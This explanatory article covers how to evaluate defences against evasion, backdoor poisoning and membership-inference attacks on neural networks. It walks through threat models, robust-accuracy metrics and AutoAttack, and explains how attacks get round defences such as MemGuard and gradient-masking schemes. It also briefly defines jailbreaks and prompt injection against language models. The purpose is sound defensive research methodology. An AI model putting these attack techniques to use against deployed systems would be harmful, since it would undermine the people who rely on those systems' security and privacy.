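# How to measure whether defences against adversarial, poisoning and privacy attacks on neural networks work

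## What must be specified before a defence can be tested?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against those attacks. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A training procedure automatically adjusts these values step by step until the network gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples, called the training data. A network trained on labelled photographs becomes an image classifier, and one trained on large amounts of text becomes a language model.

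*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on classifiers and similar systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. According to the taxonomy, engineers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, without any proof of security. Confidence in such a defence therefore depends on how well it was tested, and the tests have often been unreliable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence against altered inputs.

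### Evasion, poisoning and membership inference

An evasion attack happens after training. Without changing the model, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The change is usually so slight that a person would still recognise the input at once. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who fooled a sign classifier by sticking black and white stickers on road signs. Language models have their own versions of this attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives the model to make it produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and meant to divert it from its user's task.

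A poisoning attack works through the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes the usual method. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to a small share of the training images and changes the labels of those images to one of the attacker's choice. A network trained on the resulting data learns both the ordinary task and a backdoor. For example, it classifies normal photographs of stop signs correctly but misclassifies those that contain the trigger. In a clean-label attack, which is harder to spot, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker may not need access to the files, because they can put stickers on real stop signs and hope that somebody photographs them for a training set.

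Privacy attacks target the training data. The simplest is membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that if a model was trained on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's clinical record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. The guess is possible because models tend to give more confident answers on their training examples than on new ones. To learn what that difference looks like, Shokri and colleagues trained shadow models, which imitate the target but have known training records. Their attack reached an accuracy of over 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas. Medical models may be especially exposed, because models trained on small hospital cohorts often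 memorise a good deal (*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, 2026).

### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on who is attacking. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) points out that any system withstands an adversary who observes and corrupts nothing, while no system withstands an omnipotent one. The tester therefore has to specify which attackers between these extremes the defence must withstand. The threat model does this by stating what the attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence and argue that, without it, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

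The attacker's goal determines which errors count as successful attacks. Some attackers benefit from any misclassification. The author of a malicious program needs the detector to classify that program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

The threat model must limit what an attacker can change, since without a limit the attacker could replace a photograph with a different one. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change to an input allowed under a chosen measure of distance. A malware author, by contrast, may rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided that it still does its damage. In poisoning, the limits are the share of the training data that the attacker controls and whether that control extends to the labels.

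*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access that determine what an attacker knows about a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can inspect its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's score for every possible answer, such as 83% for "stop sign" and 9% for "speed limit". With black-box access to outputs, the attacker sees only the label or the generated text.

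An attacker with less access to the model can still search for adversarial inputs, but more slowly. If the attacker can see the model's scores, they can estimate the gradients by nudging the input and checking whether the score of the correct answer falls. If they can see only labels, they can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it in small steps towards the original, keeping it misclassified throughout. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use "grey-box" for any access between full knowledge and almost none, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

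An attacker's resources are queries, computing time and human effort. Nasr and colleagues allow their attackers a great deal of computing because they want to know whether a defence is effective at all, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. Security may legitimately depend on the resources an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but those attacks require more than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection.

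### One defence, different verdicts

Once the threat model is specified, testers can report results as rates. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, so testers estimate this rate with attacks. Attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed, and testers have to say which. Clean accuracy belongs beside the other two rates because a model can be perfectly stable and still useless. For example, no attack can change the output of a classifier that labels every image "stop sign".

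These rates can depend heavily on the threat model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a well-known classifier of handwritten digits, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. It was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured its robust accuracy under several threat models. It was 92% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, 7% when the limit was 0.4, and 0% when the attacker could change only 25 of the 784 pixels, but by any amount.

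The original claim concerned a budget of 0.3, so the two low figures do not refute it. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the threat model that a defence states. An attack outside that model may show that the defence has limited use, which they consider valuable research but not a break. Still, a buyer who heard "92% robust" without asking about the budget would have learned very little.

MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, failed at its purpose despite good test results. It adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores without changing the predicted label. In the paper that introduced it, *MemGuard* (2019), every attack tested became less accurate as the defence added more noise. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested it on the Texas hospital data. Half of the test records came from the training data, so blind guessing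 would be right 50% of the time. An attack that reads the scores was right for 84.0% of records without the defence and 50.0% with it, so by that measure MemGuard had removed the leak entirely.

One attack on MemGuard ignores the classifier's scores and uses only its predicted labels. It submits thousands of randomly altered copies of a record and counts how often the label stays the same, which tends to happen more often for training records. The attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training set for 80.3% of records, with or without MemGuard. Anyone who receives a classifier's scores can also work out the label, so the attack defeated MemGuard with less information than its threat model allowed.

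*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) gives a newer example, from language models. Distillation defences try to stop others from training a model on the outputs of one's own. The paper describes one that does well under one threat model but fails under another, where a prefix of a single token (a word or part of one) neutralises it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or goals. For example, how often a backdoor fires and how far a visible patch degrades a robot's performance are measures of different risks.

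### The worst case and the open design

Clean accuracy is an average, so a few thousand random test inputs are enough to estimate it. Random inputs are not enough to test security, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly be unable to tell this system from one that never fails. An attacker who can search for the failure may find it in an afternoon. For the same reason, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues, good behaviour under random corruption is no evidence of good behaviour under attack, and a trial with one fixed perturbation cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence.

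The standard assumption is that attackers know the defence. It follows a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and attackers can often work them out from the system's behaviour. The principle still allows some secrets, such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace a secret after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise at every query meets both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

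There is, however, some evidence that a company can gain something by concealing whether its model has a defence at all. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then sends it to a target they have never queried. Across nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, attackers did better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a mismatched substitute reduced the damage by an average of about 49 percentage points against an undefended target and about 5 against a defended one.

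This is advice for running a system, and it does little to weaken the case for testing with the design disclosed. The benefit appears against attackers who have no access to the target before attacking. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and whether a model has a defence is not. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse, so white-box testing covers more cases.

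### What attacks and proofs can establish

If an attack stays within the threat model and changes the model's answer on an image that still plainly shows a stop sign, it proves that a weakness exists, however clumsy the method. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the tester can't tell whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those nobody has thought of.

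Checking every allowed input would remove the doubt, but Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings, which in effect rules it out for large networks. What researchers can do is close in on the answer from both sides. Attacks show that the worst case is at least this bad. A certificate, a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a given prediction, shows that it is no worse than that. For a fixed set of test inputs:

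certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, the best attack so far changes its answer on 40 of them, and a proof shows that no permitted attack can change its answer on another 35. The robust accuracy on this set is then between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 25 images are undecided. A better attack could lower the upper bound and a better proof could raise the lower one, but attacks alone can't establish a lower bound above zero.

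For privacy the quantity of interest is leakage, so the directions swap:

leakage that attacks reveal ≤ true leakage ≤ leakage that a proof permits

The proof here usually takes the form of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change what training produces. The 50.0% for the score-reading attack on MemGuard was only ever a lower estimate of the leak, and the 80.3% that followed is a lower estimate too, if a much better one. (Both come from a finite sample of records and carry the usual statistical error.)

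The tightness of such an estimate depends on the effort behind it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that even under a single threat model, the verdict on a defence changed with how fully the attacker used the powers the model allowed. A proof does not depend on effort in this way, but it covers only the stated threat model, which can be badly chosen. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of them redrew 50 test digits by hand, within that limit, to look like other digits. The classifier mostly kept its original answers, as the proof implied, and agreed with human readers on 12% of the images.

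## Which numbers describe robustness to adversarial examples?

The usual headline figure for a defended image classifier is its robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. Take a classifier f that assigns the label f(x) to an image x, and a test set of n images x₁, …, xₙ whose correct labels are y₁, …, yₙ. Write δ for a change to an image and ‖δ‖ for the size of that change. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

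RA(ε) = (number of images xᵢ with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ of size ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) ÷ n

The important words are "for every": a single successful change is enough to lose an image.

Robust accuracy counts all n images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Attack success rate usually counts only the images the classifier gets right without an attack. A classifier with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy therefore has an attack success rate of 21.3%, although it misclassifies 26.29% of the test set under attack.

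### From one budget to a curve

Robust accuracy at one budget does not show whether the surviving images would fail at a slightly larger one. The minimum perturbation does. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about a given image:

d*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

An image's minimum perturbation, d*, is 0 if the classifier already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d* greater than ε, so the minimum perturbations give a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Suppose five images have minimum perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The curve starts at 80%, which is the clean accuracy, and falls to 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 0% at 12.

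The left end of the curve shows how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers from the leaderboard averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best undefended classifier but only 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. More than a third of the 12-point gap therefore reflects the choice of network, and the remaining 7.6 points are a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence.

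Attacks give only an upper estimate of the curve, as they do at a single budget, because the change an attack finds is at least as large as the true minimum. The estimate can be far too high. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 ordinary pretrained image models with a method that follows the gradient in small steps, keeping ε fixed and varying the number of steps. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks.

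Across the 42 models, the share of answers that survived 10 steps did not predict the further loss at 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006). How much more damage 10 steps did than a single step was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.811. These models had no defence, so their collapse is not surprising. Two robust accuracies at the same ε are comparable only if similar effort went into the attacks.

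### Four ways to measure a change

A budget also has no meaning until the tester chooses a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Four norms are common, and each gives a different size when the values of a three-value image change by 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

| Norm | How it measures a change | Size of the example |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | Number of values that change | 2 |
| l1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | 0.7 |
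| l2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 |
| l∞ ("l-infinity") | Largest change to any one value | 0.4 |

An l0 budget suits an attacker who can replace a few pixels completely, and an l∞ budget suits one who can alter every pixel slightly. The MNIST digit classifier that scored 92% against an attacker with an l∞ budget scored 0% against one with an l0 budget.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), all on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 change of 1.74, over three times the l2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l∞ budget. Each budget allows changes that the other doesn't, so robustness under one does not imply robustness under the other.

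In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested 30 defended classifiers under all four norms. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained against l∞ changes, kept about 67% accuracy at the usual l∞ budget but about 8% at an l1 budget of 12. Another, trained against l0 changes, ranked first of 20 under l0 but had 0% accuracy at the usual l∞ budget.

### Combining attacks image by image

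Testers normally run several attacks, and they should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, attack B on images 3 to 5, and attack C on image 6. Taken separately, A and B each leave 70% accuracy and C leaves 90%. Together, they produce allowed changes that fool the classifier on images 1 to 6, leaving only images 7 to 10 correctly classified. The tester should therefore report 40%, not the 70% left by the best single attack.

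This follows from the definition, which counts an image only if it survives every allowed change, whichever method produces it. It also matches what an attacker would do, since someone with a copy of the model can try all three attacks on each image and send whichever result works. The 70% would be right only for an attacker who had to use one method for all ten images. Like any figure from attacks, the 40% is only an upper bound.

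Attack C looks nearly useless on its own, but leaving it out would raise the reported figure to 50%. An attack is worth including if it succeeds on inputs where the others fail. All the attacks must use the same norm and stay within the same budget, since otherwise the pooled figure measures robustness to an attacker with more freedom than the threat model allows.

The difference is often smaller in real tests than in this example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under the per-image worst case of four attacks, which it calls "ensemble accuracy". For one CIFAR-10 defence in its comparison, accuracy was 51.07% under the strongest single attack, and ensemble accuracy was 49.73%.

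### Attack frontiers and defence frontiers

Scionis and colleagues apply the same rule to whole curves. Their pool contains seven attack algorithms that search for minimum perturbations, though not all seven work under every norm. They also run attacks from several random starting points and aim some runs at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. For every image, they keep the smallest successful perturbation from any run. The curve of these values is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can produce.

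The Attack Optimality Index, which they take over from an earlier benchmark called AttackBench, measures how close one attack comes to the frontier. Let E be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches 0% accuracy. An attack that never worked would leave the accuracy at its clean level all the way to E, and the area under that flat line is clean accuracy × E. The index compares how much of this area the attack removes with how much the whole pool removes:

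AOI = (clean accuracy × E − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (clean accuracy × E − area under the frontier)

The area under a curve up to E is the average minimum perturbation, with values above E counted as E. Suppose the classifier gets four images right, and the smallest perturbations found by the pool of attacks are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then E is 4 and the area under the frontier is 2.5. If one attack needs 1, 2, 4 and 6, the 6 counts as 4, so its area is 2.75 and its index is (4 − 2.75) ÷ (4 − 2.5), or about 0.83.

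An index of 1 shows only that an attack matched the best of this pool, and a stronger attack might exist outside it. The index also depends heavily on the most resistant image. Adding a fifth image to the example, on which both the attack and the pool need a change of 100, raises the same attack's index from 0.83 to 0.99. Most of the published scores exceed 97%, so attacks with slightly different scores can differ considerably on particular images.

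Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks that need fewer queries by repeatedly adding whichever run improved the average index most per query. They compared their largest set, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the leaderboard's main scores. On 13 defences not used to select the attacks, average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower under the new set than under AutoAttack for l2 attacks, but 0.2 points higher for l∞ attacks. The largest difference was for an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set.

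Their second index, the Defense Optimality Index, ranks defences against a defence frontier. For each image, the frontier takes the largest minimum perturbation that any defence in the comparison achieved. A classifier's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. This ranks defences without choosing a single budget, but it hides differences at particular budgets that a buyer may need to know about. Suppose that on two images one defence has minimum perturbations of 2 and 6, and another has 4 and 4. The frontier is 4 and 6, and both defences score 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Yet the first keeps 50% accuracy at budgets of both 3 and 5, while the second drops from 100% to 0%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where on the curve a defence is strong, and advise choosing by the range that matters for the intended use. The index also depends on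 which defences are compared, so adding a better one can lower the others' scores.

There is still a good case against ranking defences at a single budget. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences ranked at a range of l2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under l∞. Some of this movement was to be expected, because the order largely follows clean accuracy at very small budgets and the CIFAR-10 group mixed classifiers trained against different norms. Under l∞, only one pair of defences reversed order solely at budgets above the customary one. A leaderboard at a single ε is therefore less arbitrary for similar defences with the same training goal than the count of 17 suggests, but publishing the full curve of accuracy against ε takes little extra work once the minimum perturbations are known.

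All the attacks in this pool use gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that the results are unreliable for defences that make gradients useless to an attacker, and such a defence could get a high index without being robust.

### Defences that may abstain

Some defences try to detect an attack and then decline to answer. The basic formula does not fit them, since an abstention is neither the correct label nor a wrong one. A sensible rule treats the two kinds of input differently. On an unaltered image, the defence must give the right answer, and abstaining counts as a failure. On an altered image, it may either give the right answer or abstain:

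RA with abstention (ε) = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and, for every δ of size ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(xᵢ + δ) equal to yᵢ or "abstain") ÷ n

Suppose a defence answers 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 6. An attacker can force a wrong answer on 30 of the 90, only an abstention on another 25, and neither on the remaining 35. Robust accuracy is then 60% if abstentions under attack are harmless and 35% if they count as failures.

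Whether an abstention should count as a successful defence depends on the attacker's goal. If a malware scanner passes doubtful files to an analyst, an abstention stops the attack. But if a vehicle has to halt whenever it cannot read a sign, an attacker who wants to block traffic succeeds by causing abstentions. A report that gives figures for both ways of counting is useful in either case. For both figures, the attacks have to target the classifier and the detector together, because the detector may catch an example built to fool only the classifier but miss one from a better attack.

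Accuracy on accepted inputs alone is a poor substitute, because a defence that rejects 99 of 100 images and classifies the other one correctly would score 100%. The more lenient of the two robust accuracies can also mislead, because a detector that abstained at the slightest noise would keep its full clean accuracy at every budget but be useless with an ordinary camera. Testers can detect this problem by also counting abstentions on images with harmless changes, such as compression or mild blur.

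### Do the counted errors matter?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. As of April 2026, that was still the top entry on RobustBench by best known robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a later defence that modifies the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers that to 73.10%, which is the figure to use under the rule for combining attacks. Bunzel names MeanSparse the most robust based on AutoAttack alone. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard does not list its classifier, so it is unclear whether that result is better than the 73.71%.

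Part of the gap between a score of 73.71% and 100% may be impossible to close, because some altered images no longer clearly show the object in their label. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images that their classifier got wrong and asked three members of their team, and the language model GPT-4, to label them. The three people got about 64% right on average, and did markedly better on the same images without the changes. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, as with an altered image of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to them.

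The researchers estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of 10,000 altered images. This assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, which nobody checked, so the figure is closer to an upper bound for these three people. It also does not measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network, not the people. A separate extrapolation from hundreds of training runs predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. The two estimates agree, which fits the idea that the benchmark itself has a ceiling, but three insiders and an extrapolation are weak evidence for exactly where that ceiling is.

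Removing the 727 invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. However, the team looked for invalid images only among those that the classifier got wrong, so removing them could only raise the score. A fair count would have people examine the altered images that the classifier got right as well as those it got wrong, without knowing its answers.

Such precautions matter because developers have an interest in explaining away successful attacks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), one side of a dispute over a particular defence, argues that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see, for example by turning a house into a road. Settling that point requires independent human judges. The note also argues that the attacks which had reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero exceeded the stated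 budget, which anyone can check by measuring the size of the changes. It reports preliminary accuracy above 20% when the budget is enforced on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Even high robust accuracy on valid images does not show that a classifier divides images into categories as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers gave conflicting labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures made using its labels, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because each choice matched one classifier's label and not the other's, but none of the four did clearly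 better than its rivals.

A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult and are not typical photographs, so the gap is weak evidence about everyday accuracy. It does show that stability under small changes and agreement with human categories are separate properties, so testers who care about both need to measure each one.

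## Why do fixed sets of attacks overstate robustness?

Many developers test a new defence with a static attack set, a collection of attacks chosen before the defence existed and not adapted to it. For image classifiers, the usual choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its main scores. For language models, it may be a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Any set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound from a static set can be far above the true value.

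A recent example is the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence. It copies an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to the copies, and combines the predictions of several layers of the network by an unusual rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 8/255 was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Attacks built for this defence reduced these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, so it could be off by several points, but the gap is far larger. *A Note on Implementation Errors* correctly reported that an earlier version of the attack exceeded the budget, but these results come from a corrected version that stays within it.

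### Old attacks, tuned defences and limited computing

A fixed set of attacks can overstate robustness for four reasons. The attacks are older than the defence, the developer may have tuned the defence on them, their computing budget is fixed, and the defence may stop them from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

An attack chosen in advance isn't tailored to the defence being tested. AutoAttack, for example, has no component that deals with the unusual combining rule in "ensemble everything everywhere". Zhang and colleagues worked around that rule, and this gave their attack its largest single improvement on CIFAR-10, lowering the defence's accuracy under attack from 54.0% to 32.6%.

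They had reached the 54.0% mainly by using more computing time. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and a plain gradient attack with 500 steps already did better. Scionis and colleagues point out that someone with more computing time available cannot use it to get a tighter estimate from AutoAttack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue against artificial limits on an attacker's computing, because a defence that only takes ten times as long to break is no more robust.

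Thermometer encoding shows the effect of tuning. This defence replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples generated during training. They used their own attack to generate these examples, and the network kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the same attack. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

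A developer who tries twenty versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score has tuned the defence to AutoAttack, even if no version was trained against it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the finished defence, to a test on data that the developer has not yet used.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients to search for adversarial examples. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), relies on a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. For an l∞ budget, each step is

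xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(gₖ))

where gₖ is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ, η is the step size, and P moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range back to the nearest allowed value. If gₖ is zero or points in a useless direction, the search fails. The tester then counts the image as robust, although an adversarial example may still lie within the budget and an attacker may find it by other means. This is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three forms.

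Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful gradient. In thermometer encoding, raising a brightness value from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, while raising it to 0.71 changes the code abruptly. Without adversarial training, the encoding seemed to give 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%.

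Rounding can unintentionally reduce the gradient used by an attack to zero. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Every term in its gradient contains either 1 − p or the probability of a wrong label, so if the classifier is confident enough for p to round to 1, the whole gradient is zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in ordinary trained classifiers for voting data. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy, which fell to 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but to 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks. Dividing the classifier's raw scores by a constant lowers its confidence without changing any predicted label, and this alone made PGD, a gradient-based attack,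 much more effective.

Defences that use randomness to classify an image produce stochastic gradients, so the gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

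Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes an image through a long chain of computations. The gradient of the chain is the product of one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so numerical errors can easily make the gradient useless for an attack. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to turn each input into a more typical image before classifying it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that the long computation made a direct attack impractical. Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable gradient with an approximation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

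Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, including thermometer encoding, the resizing defence and PixelDefend. All nine were presented, without a proof, as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. Each attack stayed within the threat model stated in the defence's paper, so the results refute the original claims for those seven. They did not refute the claims for the other two, which used forms of adversarial training.

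Developers still propose defences with this flaw. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an image-compression defence that does well against attacks that use its own gradients but fails against black-box attacks and attacks that use approximate gradients.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to prevent two common errors, badly chosen attack settings and reliance on a single kind of attack. The user sets nothing except the threat model. The set contains four attacks:

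1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At certain checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found. AutoAttack runs it once, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses a different loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong labels.
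3. FAB uses gradients to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, again with nine target labels.
4. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss counters masking by overconfident classifiers. In its basic form, for an image that the classifier gets right, it is

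DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest raw scores. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000. A developer can therefore multiply the scores to make the classifier more confident, but this leaves the loss unchanged. The version in AutoAttack is built around the score of the target label but has the same property.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

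Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised classifiers, after modifying the attacks to average over the randomness, and got lower figures than reported for all nine. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

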